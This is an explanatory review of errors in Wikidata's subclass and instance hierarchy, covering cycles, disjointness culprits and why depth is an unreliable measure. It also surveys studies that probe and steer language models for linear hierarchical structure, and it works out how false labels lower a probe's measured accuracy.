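If a class falls under two disjoint classes, so does everything below it. Doğan and Patel-Schneider therefore looked for the highest class in each group of violations and called it the *culprit*. For example, bow fell under both gun and draft weapon, and its 26 subclasses inherited the contradiction. Correcting bow would very likely correct all of them too.

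The study found 14,480 culprits, 13,520 of which involved the classes "abstract entity" and "concrete object". On average, each culprit accounted for about six subclass violations and 687 instance violations, though the distribution was very uneven.

Even the number of culprits is much larger than the number of separate mistakes. A query found that 10,656 of them, nearly three quarters, were subclasses of gene. Editors had used gene both for a sequence of bases, which is abstract information, and for the physical molecules in an organism. Gene itself fell only under abstract entity, so it was not a culprit, but many of its subclasses also fell under concrete object, and each of those became a culprit. Doğan and Patel-Schneider concluded that genes are physical and that removing the links that put gene under abstract entity would resolve all these cases. They had not yet done so when they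 wrote the paper, because the change would have interfered with their other investigations.

They estimate that all the culprits come from at most 3,728 mistakes, counting the one above gene and one for each of the 3,727 culprits unrelated to gene. (The 3,727 figure uses a slightly higher count of gene-related culprits, 10,753.) The true number of mistakes could be far lower if other culprits also share a cause.

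One class, "biological sequence", had caused around 50,000 more subclass violations, which are not in the totals because Doğan and Patel-Schneider fixed it first as a trial. It was under both concrete object, through "biomolecular structure", and abstract entity, through "sequence". Without the fix, it would have accounted for more than a third of all subclass violations.

They made biological sequence abstract, following an outside ontology that treats the equivalent class as data, but they propose to make gene physical. Both decisions are defensible. As these cases show, we can infer from a contradiction only that one of two labels is false, and someone still has to decide which.

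In many of the other mistakes, as in the city and film chains, one class stands for two related things. "Food waste" can mean discarded food or the act of wasting food, and Wikidata placed it under superclasses for both. Other mistakes are simpler, such as making "linguistic rights activist" a subclass of social movement, which implied that every such activist was a movement. Lakes are usually natural, but Wikidata made lake a subclass of natural object without allowing for exceptions, so artificial lakes were classed as both natural and artificial.

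In *A Call to Improve the Wikidata Ontology*, Patel-Schneider (2025) still lists questionable subclass relationships and disjointness violations among the main issues, and says that fixing them has received less attention than adding new classes.

### What share of ancestor labels is false?

Peng and colleagues (2024) made the most direct attempt to check ancestor labels across Wikidata. They sampled 100,000 items and collected nearly a million statements that placed an item under a direct class or an ancestor class. They then used a language model, Mixtral 8x7B, to classify whether each statement was true, given short descriptions of the item and the class. They report that the model classified 43% of all the statements as true, compared with 70% for their own cleaned hierarchy.

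Mixtral's 57% rejection rate is not a reliable estimate of how many of Wikidata's ancestor labels are false. Mixtral also rejected 30% of the statements from the cleaned hierarchy, which it had helped to build, so its judgments were not an independent check on that hierarchy. Peng and colleagues note that general classes such as "corporate body" are harder for it to judge than specific ones such as "poet", and Wikidata's upper levels contain many general classes. The sample was not typical of Wikidata either, because it was limited to items with an English Wikipedia page, included no more than 1,000 items per class, and placed some people under their occupations, which Wikidata does not record as class links.

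The share of labels that are false therefore remains unknown. The disjointness study shows that at least about 2% of items have a false ancestor, but each of those items may also have dozens of true ones. Still, false ancestors affect millions of items, while only dozens of subclass cycles are known.

### Which labels each defect affects

| Label | Subclass cycle | Instance loop | False superclass |
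|---|---|---|---|
| Direct parent | Wrong for at least one class in the cycle | Often the item itself | Wrong for one class |
| Ancestor membership | Everything in or below the cycle falls under every class in it | The item falls under itself | Everything at or below the lower class gains false ancestors |
| Relative generality | Each class in the cycle contains the others | No change if the loop is a single link | An unrelated class counts as more general |
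| Depth | The longest route never ends, but the shortest still exists | Little effect | May change, depending on the route |
| Distance | Classes in the cycle may be too close together | Little effect | Unrelated classes may be too close together |

Errors in ancestor labels also tend to come in clusters. In a test based on the May 2026 data, for example, every film has the false label "condition" if the researcher asks about that class. One link could therefore produce 1,000 false labels in a test with 1,000 films, but at most one in a test of direct parents.

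## Why is depth in Wikidata's hierarchy an unreliable measure?

Depth, the number of links between a class and "entity", is meant to show how specific the class is. It is unreliable in Wikidata for two reasons, both of which would remain even if every link were correct. First, many classes have several routes of different lengths to "entity", so they have no single depth. Second, a link can be a small step in one subject and a large one in another, so two classes at the same depth can differ greatly in how specific they are.

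### One class, several routes

Doğan and Patel-Schneider describe multiple parents as part of Wikidata's design rather than an error. Editors can use them to classify things in several independent ways at once. Human, for example, falls under both "concrete object" and "individual entity".

In the March 2024 dump, Peng and colleagues found that airport was a direct subclass of both aerodrome and station, and that aerodrome was itself a subclass of station. If station has only one route to "entity", k links long, and aerodrome has no other parent, then airport has one route of k + 1 links and another of k + 2.

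| Rule | Airport's depth | If an editor deletes the direct link to station | If the graph has a cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path | k + 1 | Rises to k + 2 | Still works |
| Longest path | k + 2 | No change | No limit |
| Average path | k + 1.5 | Rises to k + 2 | Undefined |

The direct link is redundant, because the other two already imply it. Deleting it would leave airport's ancestors unchanged but increase the class's shortest-path depth. Redundant links don't affect the longest path, because a longer route always connects the same two classes.

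When depth is measured by the shortest path, a class can also be less deep than its own superclass. Doğan and Patel-Schneider argue that editors could add even a trivial split directly under "entity", such as apples and non-apples, without causing problems elsewhere. That is true of ancestor labels, but apple would then have a depth of 1, and a researcher who used depth to measure generality would conclude that apple is more general than fruit. Something similar happened in the taxonomy that Peng and colleagues extracted in 2024, where testbed was directly below "entity". Elevator test tower was a subclass of both testbed and tower, so its depth was 2 regardless of the depth of tower.

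The longest path avoids this problem, because a subclass's longest path is always at least one link longer than its superclass's. However, a single elaborate chain above a class can determine its depth. The average path length gives more weight to the most branched parts of the graph. For example, if one of a class's two parents has a single path of three links and the other has nine paths of nine links, the class has one path of four links and nine of ten, which average 9.4.

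Cycles make the longest path endless, and an average over all paths would have to include infinitely many. Researchers can avoid this by deleting a link from each cycle, but the result may depend on which link they delete. For example, one cycle leads from "axiom" up to "first principle", then to "principle" and back to "axiom". Suppose that "axiom" and "principle" each have another parent at depth 4. If a search down from "entity" reaches "principle" first, it deletes the link from "principle" up to "axiom", and the longest path to "axiom" is 7. If it reaches "axiom" first, it deletes the link from "axiom" up to "first principle", and the longest path is 5. The shortest path is 5 in both cases.

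### How many routes are there?

The number of routes from a class to "entity" is the sum of its parents' numbers, so it can grow very quickly. If a class has two parents, each of those has two parents, and so on for six levels, there are 2⁶ = 64 routes. Three papers give averages for Wikidata, counting from an instance up to "entity":

| Dump | Source | Maximum depth | Average number of routes | Redundant links |
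|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Suchanek and colleagues | not given | 44 | 377,000 |
| March 2024 | Peng and colleagues | 20 | 37 | 500,000 |
| May 2026 | Peng and colleagues | 22 | 75 | 511,000 |

The two papers extract the hierarchy differently, so their counts do not show that the number of routes doubled between 2024 and 2026. The 2024 paper usually treats an item with both kinds of link as an instance. The 2026 paper counts an item as a class if it has either a subclass or an instance that has a label and a description, and then removes nearly all metaclasses. Neither paper explains how much of this preparation came before the counts for Wikidata itself.

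The number of classes per instance is further evidence that the methods differ. Suchanek and colleagues report 8.4 classes per instance in Wikidata, compared with 46.8 in the 2026 paper. Three years of editing seems unlikely to explain a more than fivefold increase.

Even if the method stays the same, a single edit could change the average considerably. In 2023, about 39 million of Wikidata's 103 million entities were scholarly articles. If the average covers all entities, an edit that gave the class "scholarly article" 50 more routes would raise it by about 19.

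The maximum depths are also hard to interpret. Elsewhere in the 2024 paper, depth means the shortest distance from "entity". If the figure of 20 uses the same definition, the shortest route for at least one class is 20 links, and the longest route in Wikidata could be much longer. *Knowledge Graphs on the Web* (Heist, Hertling and colleagues, 2020) reports an average depth of 6.43 for what it calls Wikidata's "class tree", but a class with several parents can have several depths, and the paper doesn't explain which one it used.

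Preparing the data can change depth too. In Wikidata, "award for best screenplay" was a subclass of "award for best book", which was a subclass of "literary award". In 2024, Peng and colleagues skipped "award for best book" because it had no description, which made that route one link shorter. Their finished taxonomy had a maximum depth of 13 and an average of 2.9 routes, compared with 20 and 37 for Wikidata.

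### One link in ten is redundant

The 500,000 redundant links in March 2024 were about 10% of Wikidata's 4.8 million subclass-of links. The 2026 paper reports 511,000 but doesn't give the total number of links, so the share can't be calculated from it.

The share of classes with an ambiguous depth may differ from this 10%. A redundant link high in the hierarchy can shorten the routes of every class below it, while one that isn't on a shortest path leaves shortest-path depth unchanged. A class can also have more than one redundant link. Zhao and Takeda give the example of mining of metal ores, whose parents include mining, extractive industry and industry. If each of these parents is a subclass of the next, the links to the last two are redundant, and the route through all three is two links longer than the direct link to industry.

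### Measuring disagreement between parents

Zhao and Takeda use differences in parents' depths as one of three warning signs that an item may be badly classified. They first remove any redundant parents. Then they find the shortest path from each remaining parent to "entity" and calculate the variance of these lengths:

variance = (1/n) × Σ (lᵢ − m)²

Here n is the number of remaining parents, lᵢ is the depth of parent i, and m is the mean of those depths. For an item whose parents have depths of 2, 3 and 8:

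1. The mean is (2 + 3 + 8) / 3 = 4.33.
2. The differences from the mean are −2.33, −1.33 and 3.67.
3. Their squares are 5.44, 1.78 and 13.44, which add up to 20.67 before rounding.
4. Dividing by 3 gives a variance of 6.89.

Without the parent at depth 8, the variance would be only 0.25. But a high variance doesn't mean that parent is wrong, since an item can correctly have one very general parent and one very specific one.

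An item can also have a low variance when its depth is ambiguous. An item with one parent always scores 0, even if that parent has dozens of routes to "entity". Airport would also score 0 in the example above, because station is a redundant parent and only aerodrome would remain.

Zhao and Takeda also combine scores that are on different scales. They add the variance to two other scores, each multiplied by a weight. Those two scores range from 0 to 1, whereas the variance has no upper limit. With equal weights, a variance of 6.89 would add more to the total than the other two scores could together.

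### Equal depth, unequal generality

Even if every class had exactly one route to the top, making depth unambiguous, depth might not measure generality. In the hierarchies that Sakata and colleagues built for their experiments, each node has one parent, but level 3 contains countries, such as Japan, in the location hierarchy and individuals, such as Tiger Woods, in the person hierarchy. By default, Sakata and colleagues fit a separate linear map for each subject and each step between levels, so they don't have to assume that level 3 means the same thing in both hierarchies.

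*Semantic Similarity in a Taxonomy* (Resnik, 2011) describes the same problem in WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning. One WordNet link covers the small step from rabbit ears to television antenna, while another covers the much larger step from phytoplankton to living thing. Resnik also notes that some areas, such as biological categories, can be much denser than others.

Resnik compared the number of links between words with students' ratings of their similarity on a scale from 0 to 4. Bird and crane were three links apart, as were monk and slave, but students rated the first pair 2.97 on average and the second 0.55. Across 28 pairs, the correlation between link counts and ratings was 0.66. A measure based on how often words occur in text reached 0.79, and people who repeated the rating task averaged 0.90. The test was small and did not use Wikidata, but it shows that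 one link can represent a much larger change in meaning than another.

Wikidata's level of detail is also uneven. *Who Models the World?* (Piscopo and Simperl, 2018) studied its development up to September 2017 and found "uneven breadth and depth", with depth positively associated with the activity of a group of editors termed leaders. This suggests that depth may partly reflect who has been editing, although an association doesn't prove it.

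There seems to be no published breakdown of Wikidata's depth by subject. The available figures are mostly counts of classes. Suchanek and colleagues counted a million subclasses of chemical entity that had no instances, out of about 2.7 million classes in Wikidata. Heist and colleagues found more than 600 subclasses of scientist in Wikidata but only four in DBpedia, another large knowledge base. These counts don't show depth, because the 600 subclasses could all be one link below scientist or could form long chains.

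Some links add depth but little information. According to *Machine Knowledge* (2020), the city of Paris fell under 60 Wikidata classes, 20 of which had names such as "object", "unit" and "whole". A route through several such classes is longer, but it doesn't make Paris any more specific.

One alternative is to measure generality by counting a class's instances, as *Does Wikidata Support Analogical Reasoning?* (2022) does. If the count includes the instances of subclasses, a superclass can never have fewer than its subclass, and adding a class between them changes neither count. The paper also compares the number of instances in a subclass and its parent, which can identify links where the subclass is hardly narrower than the parent.

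But instance counts depend on what editors have chosen to record. In May 2026, 93% of Wikidata's classes had no instances, so many specific classes would tie at zero. Bulk imports would also make some classes, such as scholarly article, look unusually general.

### Distance has the same problems

Redundant links also affect the distance between two classes. Airport is one link from station, but it would be two links away if an editor deleted the direct link. Aerodrome would still be one link from airport, but a direct subclass of station with no other connection to airport would be three links from airport instead of two.

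Some similarity measures combine distance with depth and are therefore exposed to errors in both. One is the Wu-Palmer measure, which *Description and Evaluation of Semantic Similarity Measures Approaches* (2013) defines as:

similarity = 2N / (N₁ + N₂ + 2N)

N is the depth of the two classes' closest common ancestor, and N₁ and N₂ are their distances from it. In the paper's example, fever and diarrhoea are each two links below "signs and symptoms", which has a depth of 3, so their similarity is 6 / (2 + 2 + 6) = 0.6. If someone linked "signs and symptoms" directly to the top class, its shortest-path depth would fall to 1 and the similarity to 2 / (2 + 2 + 2) = 0.33, although nothing about fever or diarrhoea would have changed.

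The Leacock-Chodorow measure instead uses the maximum depth of the whole hierarchy, D. *Evaluation of taxonomic and neural embedding methods for calculating semantic similarity* (2022) gives it as −log(d / 2D), where d is the distance between the two classes. With natural logarithms, raising D from 20 to 22, the two maximum depths reported for Wikidata, would add about 0.1 to every score. The ranking of pairs would stay the same, but more pairs would pass a fixed threshold for "similar".

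Multiple parents can also make unrelated classes look close. Testbed and tower are only two links apart if the path can go down to their shared subclass, elevator test tower, and back up. This can't happen in a tree, because no class has two parents. A researcher can rule out such paths by counting only those that go up to a common ancestor and then down. But a false superclass can still create a misleading shortcut, and a link counts the same in a detailed subject as in a sparse one.

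## How do researchers test language models for linear hierarchical structure?

Researchers have tested language models on direct parents, ancestors, depth and distance, but mostly with labels from sources other than Wikidata. Some tests only use a probe to read the hierarchy from the model's activations. Others also change the activations and check whether the model's answers change as expected, which is better evidence that the model uses the information.

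### Turning a set of words into a vector

In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) study the last step of a language model, where it chooses the next token. By then the model has condensed the text so far into a list of numbers, λ. For every token y in its vocabulary, it also stores a list of the same length, the token's *unembedding* γ(y). The token's *logit* is the dot product λ·γ(y), calculated by multiplying matching numbers and adding up the results. A higher logit makes the token more likely. Most of the results are for Gemma 2B, a small model with a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, and those for LLaMA 3 8B were similar.

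The dot product of two unembeddings has no fixed meaning. Someone could stretch the whole space of unembeddings, make the opposite change to λ, and get a model with exactly the same output. Park and colleagues therefore look for a version of the space in which concepts that can vary independently, such as a text's language and the sex of the person it describes, are perpendicular. They estimate it like this:

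g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) × (γ(y) − average γ)

This step, called whitening, subtracts the average unembedding and rescales the space so that the vocabulary is equally spread out in every direction.

Each concept is a set of synonyms in WordNet. For each one, Park and colleagues collect all the words at or below it, so "dog" is in the sets for both mammal and animal. They add plurals and capitalised forms, and keep the 593 noun concepts that have at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary. (They also test 364 verb concepts.) They then estimate a vector for each concept w in three steps:

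1. Find the average m and the covariance C of g(y) over the concept's words.
2. Compute C⁻¹m and scale it to length 1. This gives a direction d along which the words are close to one another but far from the average of the vocabulary.
3. Multiply d by d·m, the average position of the words along that direction. The result is the concept vector ℓ_w.

If the model represents the concept perfectly, g(y)·ℓ_w / |ℓ_w|² is 1 for every word in the set and 0 for every other word. Park and colleagues estimated the vectors from 70% of each set and held out the rest. For most concepts, this value averaged close to 1 for the held-out words, while it averaged close to 0 for random words. When they shuffled the unembeddings among the words, the average for the held-out words fell to about 0, so the original result depended on what the words mean.

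The sets are imprecise because a word with several meanings goes into the set for each meaning, so "crane" would count as both a bird and a machine.

### Does a child's vector contain its parent's?

Making a text more likely to mention an animal shouldn't change whether that animal is a mammal or a bird. From this requirement, Park and colleagues derive a prediction about each parent and child:

ℓ_parent · (ℓ_child − ℓ_parent) = 0

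The child's vector is the parent's vector plus a perpendicular vector. In a made-up example, animal is (2, 0), mammal is (2, 1) and bird is (2, −1). Subtracting animal from mammal leaves (0, 1), which is perpendicular to (2, 0). Moving along the animal vector then favours mammal words and bird words equally.

For WordNet nouns, the cosine of the angle between the parent's vector and the difference between child and parent was close to 0, as predicted. Random vectors are also nearly perpendicular in a space with thousands of dimensions, so Park and colleagues repeated the test with randomly chosen parents. The cosines were then far from 0, because the difference includes the parent's vector with a minus sign. If the vectors for a child and a wrong parent are perpendicular and equally long, the cosine is about −0.71.

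The choice of words could also produce the pattern, since every word for a mammal is also in the set for animal. When Park and colleagues used all the words and shuffled the unembeddings to remove their meaning, the vectors were still nearly perpendicular. They then drew a separate 70% sample of words for each concept, so that the child's words were no longer a subset of the parent's. The real cosines stayed near 0, while the shuffled ones moved to around −0.2. This gap is the main evidence that the pattern reflects meaning, and it is much smaller than the gap in the random-parent test. A LessWrong post, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, objects that this kind of orthogonality occurs practically everywhere.

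Park and colleagues also added concept vectors to λ. Moving λ from plant towards animal raised the logits of animal words relative to plant words by 5.1 on average. It changed the logits of reptile words relative to mammal words by only −0.06 on average, but the standard deviation was 1.2, so many individual pairs of words shifted noticeably.

The size of each change depends only on the concept vector and the two unembeddings, so it is the same for any text. The test therefore covers the model's final step but not the layers before it. Park and colleagues say their whitening method works only for the final layer.

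### An explanation from word counts

Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, argue that a model could acquire this geometry without any special mechanism for hierarchies. Their starting point is that words close together in WordNet tend to appear near each other in text. They measure the association between words i and j as:

M = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / (½ (P_ij + P_i P_j))

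P_ij is the probability that the two words appear close together, and P_i and P_j are their separate frequencies. M is 0 if the words appear together as often as they would by chance, and positive if more often.

On average, M falls quickly as the number of WordNet links between two words rises. Nava and Wyart fit the curve 1.967 × e^(−1.235d), where d is the distance in links. This gives about 0.57 for a parent and child, 0.17 for siblings and 0.01 for words four links apart. On the fitted curve, the association falls by about 71% with each additional link.

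Word2vec, an older method for representing words as vectors, depends on such co-occurrence statistics. Nava and Wyart prove that if M depends only on distance in a perfect binary tree, the vectors separate the broadest branches first. Their example has organism at the top, plant and animal below it, and flower, tree, bird and fish at the bottom. The direction with the most variance gives all seven words the same sign. The next one separates plants from animals, and the two after that separate flower from tree and bird from fish.

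The proof relies on symmetry. Swapping the two branches below a word leaves all distances unchanged, so the main directions can be chosen so that the two branches have either the same or opposite values along each one. Larger branches produce larger contrasts, so the broad divisions come first.

To test this, Nava and Wyart sampled up to 5,000 trees of 15 words for each suitable starting word in WordNet. Both word2vec vectors and Gemma 2B's unembeddings matched the predicted directions much better than shuffled data did. They then applied the test from Park and colleagues to vectors calculated from the fitted curve alone, without a language model. The differences between child and parent vectors were again nearly perpendicular to the parent vectors.

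This weakens the case that orthogonality shows how a model processes hierarchies, but researchers can still read the hierarchy from the model's vectors. Text contains hierarchical information, and a model trained on text could learn it as it learns other statistics. Nava and Wyart's account is also incomplete, since they don't derive how training produces the vectors in a modern language model, and they exclude words with more than one meaning.

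They also had to turn WordNet into a tree, because some of its concepts have several parents. For each of these concepts, they kept the parent that gave it the greatest depth (the longest-path rule).

### Reading parents from the middle layers

Sakata and colleagues look at earlier layers and at names that take up several tokens, neither of which the unembedding tests cover. Their method, Linear Hierarchical Encoding (LHE), estimates how a model gets from an item, such as Toyota, to its parent, automotive company. In Llama 3.1 8B, it works as follows:

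1. Give the model a multiple-choice question about the item's parent, after five examples with answers.
2. Record the item's activation s at layer 12 and the parent's activation o at layer 21.
3. Measure how small changes in s would change o, and average the result over eight training examples. This gives a matrix W, the linear map from item to parent.
4. Compute an approximate inverse of W, called a pseudo-inverse, that keeps only the 160 strongest of 4,096 dimensions. The weaker ones would mostly amplify noise.
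5. Apply the pseudo-inverse to the activations of each parent and average the results. This gives a concept vector for the parent that can be compared with the activations of items.

By default there are 12 such maps, one for each step between levels in each subject. The five subjects are locations, persons, organizations, organisms and research topics.

*Accuracy* is the share of held-out items for which the concept vectors identify the correct parent. *Causality* is the success rate when Sakata and colleagues try to change the model's answer. They subtract the old parent's vector from the item's activation h at every layer and add the new parent's:

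new h = h + β × |h| × (v_new − v_old)

The factor β sets the strength of the edit and is 0.085 for Llama 3.1 8B. The edit succeeds if the model then ranks the new parent above the old one.

They compare LHE with two simpler methods, input averaging and a linear support vector machine (SVM). Input averaging uses the average activation of a parent's items as the parent's vector. A linear SVM is a standard algorithm for finding a boundary between two groups. The table gives accuracy, then causality, both averaged over the five subjects.

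| Model | Input averaging | SVM | LHE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 51%, 20% | 64%, 37% | 84%, 57% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40%, 16% | 55%, 35% | 75%, 56% |
| Qwen3 8B | 55%, 24% | 61%, 29% | 81%, 47% |
| Qwen3 14B | 46%, 31% | 58%, 23% | 74%, 35% |

LHE has the highest average on both measures in every model, but its results vary a lot by subject. In Llama 3.1 8B, its accuracy is 93% for organizations and 52% for research topics.

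A method can have high accuracy but low causality, which a study that reported only accuracy would miss. For organisms in Qwen3 14B, LHE identifies 76% of parents, but only 12% of its edits succeed, slightly fewer than with input averaging.

Causality also depends on the wording of the question. When Sakata and colleagues replaced the multiple-choice format with sentences like "X is a Y", LHE's average causality in Llama 3.1 8B rose from 56% to 80%. The simpler methods gained even more, with the SVM reaching 63% and input averaging 55%. LHE still scored highest, but its lead over input averaging shrank.

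### Checking the result against false labels and random edits

In one control, Sakata and colleagues gave every test item a wrong parent and rescored the same predictions. Accuracy fell from 74–84% to 0.7–1.8%, because items whose true parent LHE had identified now counted as errors. The control shows that the original scores depend on matching items with their own parents. But it gives every item a random wrong label, whereas Wikidata's errors affect only some labels and tend to cluster below particular links.

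Edits in random directions succeeded less than 0.4% of the time in both Llama models and Qwen3 8B, so the size of an edit alone isn't enough to change the answer. A small neural network that could learn curved relationships reached only 34% accuracy in Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 75% for LHE. This result doesn't suggest that the linear map is too simple, although a different network might do better.

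LHE's edits also have side effects. When Sakata and colleagues applied an edit to an unrelated item that Llama 3.1 8B had answered correctly, the answer became wrong 21% of the time. The figure was 19% for the SVM, whose edits succeeded much less often.

### One map or twelve?

A single map for all subjects and levels still identified 66% of parents in Llama 3.1 8B, but its causality was only 36%. These figures rose to 72% and 51% with one map per subject, and to 75% and 56% with the default 12 maps. The shared maps had a slight disadvantage because Sakata and colleagues trained them on data that included items the model had answered incorrectly.

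A map trained on one subject could often identify parents in another, but edits made with it succeeded much less often. The directions that affect the model's answers therefore seem mostly specific to each subject. If a shared map's training data includes badly labelled items from one subject, those items could also affect the results for others, though Sakata and colleagues did not test this.

### Changing a parent and checking the ancestors

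If a model uses a hierarchy, changing an item's parent should also change its higher ancestors where necessary. Sakata and colleagues changed the parent of the city of Tiberias from Israel to Morocco in Llama 3.1 8B, using only the vectors for the two countries. The model then preferred Northern Africa to Western Asia as the next ancestor, and Africa to Asia as the one above that.

Most edits were less successful. In cases like this, where all three ancestors should change, the model switched to the new country 30% of the time, the new region 56% and the new continent 63%. Since the region changed more often than the country, the model can't always have derived the region from its answer about the country. Sakata and colleagues also say that their results don't establish step-by-step reasoning through the hierarchy.

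They also tested edits that should leave the higher ancestors unchanged, such as moving Tokyo from Japan to China, since both countries are in Eastern Asia. The region stayed correct in 85% of these cases, but this figure alone doesn't show that the edits worked, because an edit that does nothing would also preserve the region. Input averaging preserved the region in 87% of cases but changed the country in only 29%, compared with 42% for LHE.

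Across all five subjects, 1,400 of the 4,035 Llama 3.1 8B answers that should have changed did change. In 83% of the failures, the model still ranked the original answer first.

### Depth and distance in small trees

Dawes and colleagues test whether models keep track of depth and distance during a task. They ask a model to find the shortest path between two nodes in a small binary tree, and record its activations as it writes the answer. The numbers on the nodes change from tree to tree, so a probe can't just learn that node 5 is always near the top.

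Researchers first reduce the activations to the 10 directions in which they vary most. The depth probe is an ordinary linear probe. The distance probe is a matrix B that maps each activation x to a point with two to five coordinates. The distance between two points, |Bx₁ − Bx₂|, should match the number of links between the corresponding nodes.

Straight-line distances can't reproduce most trees exactly. In a seven-node binary tree, each node just below the root has three neighbours: the root and two children. Each neighbour is one link from the node and two links from the other neighbours. The node would therefore have to lie halfway between each pair of neighbours, which is impossible for three different points. This probe would show some error even on a model that represented the tree perfectly.

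Both probes still did much better than versions trained on shuffled nodes. In the 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, they worked best at around layers 25 to 35, and they were more accurate when the model had found the right path. Removing the directions the probes identified reduced the model's accuracy about as much as removing the six directions with the most variance across its reasoning.

Dawes and colleagues trained probes on trees one or two levels deep and tested them on trees with three or four levels. The distance probe still worked well, but the depth probe's predictions had a correlation of only 0.2 to 0.3 with the true values. The researchers suggest that a model can estimate distance from nearby nodes but needs a stable reference to the root to estimate depth.

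In less artificial tasks, the order was reversed, with higher correlations for depth than for distance. On GSM8K, a collection of mathematical word problems, the reasoning model's best correlations were 0.49 for depth and 0.29 for distance. On two kinds of question from HiBench, a set of hierarchical tasks, they were 0.91 for depth and 0.37 for distance. So neither label is easier to read in general. The GSM8K labels are also less certain than those for the synthetic trees, because a language model labelled how the steps in each solution fitted together.

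Removing the probe's directions also lowered accuracy on GSM8K problems that the models had solved, by 5.5 percentage points in the reasoning model and 33.8 points in the chat model. Removing the same number of random directions lowered it by 2.75 and 6.2 points, respectively.

### Hierarchies in search embeddings

Search systems often represent each text as a list of numbers called an embedding. Developers train some embedding models so that the first part of the list also works alone as a coarser embedding. Such embeddings are called Matryoshka embeddings, after the Russian nesting dolls. In *Peeling the Matryoshka*, Kim and Joe (2026) test whether the shorter versions reflect a hierarchy.

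For each concept, researchers check how many of its 10 nearest neighbours share its label in a Wikipedia or arXiv taxonomy. In three models, the first part of the list did better on this test than either an equally long random selection or the last part. This is partly expected, because training makes the first part useful by itself. The result is weaker evidence that short lists capture broad classes in particular, especially because the main comparison uses the most specific level of each taxonomy.

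Kim and Joe also train a probe called PEEL to recover the parent-child links. It turns 768 numbers into 128 with a linear function and replaces any negative results with zero, so it isn't strictly linear. Training encourages each of a parent's 128 numbers to be no larger than the child's corresponding number. The violation score measures how far a proposed parent p and child c break this rule:

v(p, c) = sum of max(0, p_k − c_k)² over all positions k

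For example, if the parent is (1, 0, 2) and the child is (1, 3, 2), the score is 0. If the roles are reversed, the score is 3² = 9. The score can therefore distinguish "a bird is an animal" from "an animal is a bird", which an ordinary distance can't do. An algorithm then chooses a tree with low violation scores. For the Wikipedia taxonomy, it also adds links so that a concept can have several parents.

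PEEL scored 0.885 for Wikipedia and 0.931 for arXiv on a scale from 0 to 1 that measures structural similarity to the correct taxonomy. The Wikipedia taxonomy has 8,033 terms and 14,673 links, or about 1.8 links per term. Kim and Joe trained the probe on 80% of these links, so the training data probably included most of the terms. They used no arXiv links in training, but that taxonomy has only 61 categories. PEEL also receives the complete list of concepts and only has to arrange them.

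### Earlier tests and a problem with repeated words

*Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (Cao, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) reviews several earlier probes that used WordNet to test BERT, an older language model. Ravichander and colleagues (2020) trained a probe to tell whether one word was a broader term for another. Its accuracy was above 90% when its training data included the narrower word, but below 60%, close to chance, when the data included neither word. The higher score may reflect what the probe had learned about particular words. Limisiewicz and Mareček (2021) trained linear probes for depth and distance, and needed only about 20 dimensions of BERT's activations. Their result covers only pairs of words in the same sentence.

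Lin and Ng tested whether BERT represents hierarchies as transitive, meaning that if A is a kind of B and B is a kind of C, then A is a kind of C. When their probe classified both direct links correctly, it also classified the implied link between A and C correctly about 80% of the time. But Cao and colleagues point out that the probe had trained on implied links as well as direct ones, so it could have learned the implied links separately. They recommend training only on direct links. This matters for labels from Wikidata because the usual ancestor query returns direct and implied classes together.

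Cao and colleagues tested six relations between words and found that models represented the properties of relations like "is a kind of" only moderately well.

### Where the labels come from

The table lists the hierarchy behind each test, the labels taken from it and how the researchers prepared the data.

| Study | Hierarchy | Labels | Preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | WordNet nouns and verbs | Ancestor membership and direct parent | Kept concepts with at least 50 words in the vocabulary |
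| Nava and Wyart | WordNet nouns | Distance | Removed ambiguous words and kept one parent per concept |
| Sakata and colleagues | Five hierarchies from different sources | Direct parent | Kept one parent per item and only items the model answered correctly |
| Dawes and colleagues | Synthetic trees, GSM8K and HiBench | Depth and distance | Used a language model to label GSM8K |
| Kim and Joe | Wikipedia and arXiv taxonomies | Direct parent | Took both taxonomies from an existing benchmark |
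| Ravichander and colleagues | WordNet | Whether one word is a broader term for another | Used only words with a single meaning |
| Limisiewicz and Mareček | WordNet | Depth and distance | Did not specify how they treated ambiguous words |

None of these studies takes its labels from Wikidata's instance-of or subclass-of links, so errors in those links can't explain the scores above, good or bad.

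Sakata and colleagues come closest to using Wikidata, but only for persons and organizations, two of their five subjects. GPT-5 proposed the entities, and they kept those that had a Wikidata entry. This confirms that Toyota exists, but not that automotive company is its correct parent. For locations they combined a list of country codes with an existing geographical dataset, and for research topics they used OpenAlex, a catalogue of academic work. The organisms came from the data of Park and colleagues, rearranged to follow biological classification.

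The location hierarchy also represents a different relation from Wikidata's class links. Cairo is part of Egypt, but it is neither an instance nor a subclass of Egypt, so even error-free class links would not link the two. Researchers repeating the experiment with Wikidata labels would need to use another property for locations.

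## How can label errors make a model appear to lack hierarchical structure?

A model can represent a hierarchy correctly and still score badly on a test if the test's labels are wrong. There seems to be no experiment that varies the errors in Wikidata's class links and measures how a probe's score changes. Nobody knows Wikidata's true error rates either, so for now any calculation of the effect's size has to assume them. The simplest calculations treat errors as random, but many of Wikidata's errors share a cause, which can change the results considerably.

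### False labels in the test set

Imagine a test that asks for each item's direct parent, with K possible parents to choose from. The probe picks the right one for a share a of the items, and a share e of the labels are false. The probe's answer matches the label in two situations:

- The answer and the label are both right. This happens for a(1 − e) of the items.
- The answer and the label are both wrong but name the same parent. If the false label is equally likely to be any of the K − 1 wrong parents, this happens for (1 − a)e/(K − 1) of the items.

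The score is the sum of the two:

observed accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e/(K − 1)

The formula also assumes that the label errors are unrelated to the probe's errors. With a true accuracy of 0.95, a label error rate of 0.2 and 20 possible parents, the formula's two parts are 0.76 and 0.0005, so the score is about 0.76. A researcher who trusted the labels would conclude that the probe gets nearly a quarter of the parents wrong, when it actually gets 5% wrong.

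| Label error rate | Perfect model | 95% true accuracy, 2 possible parents | 95% true accuracy, 20 possible parents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 94.1% | 94.1% |
| 5% | 95% | 90.5% | 90.3% |
| 10% | 90% | 86.0% | 85.5% |
| 20% | 80% | 77.0% | 76.1% |

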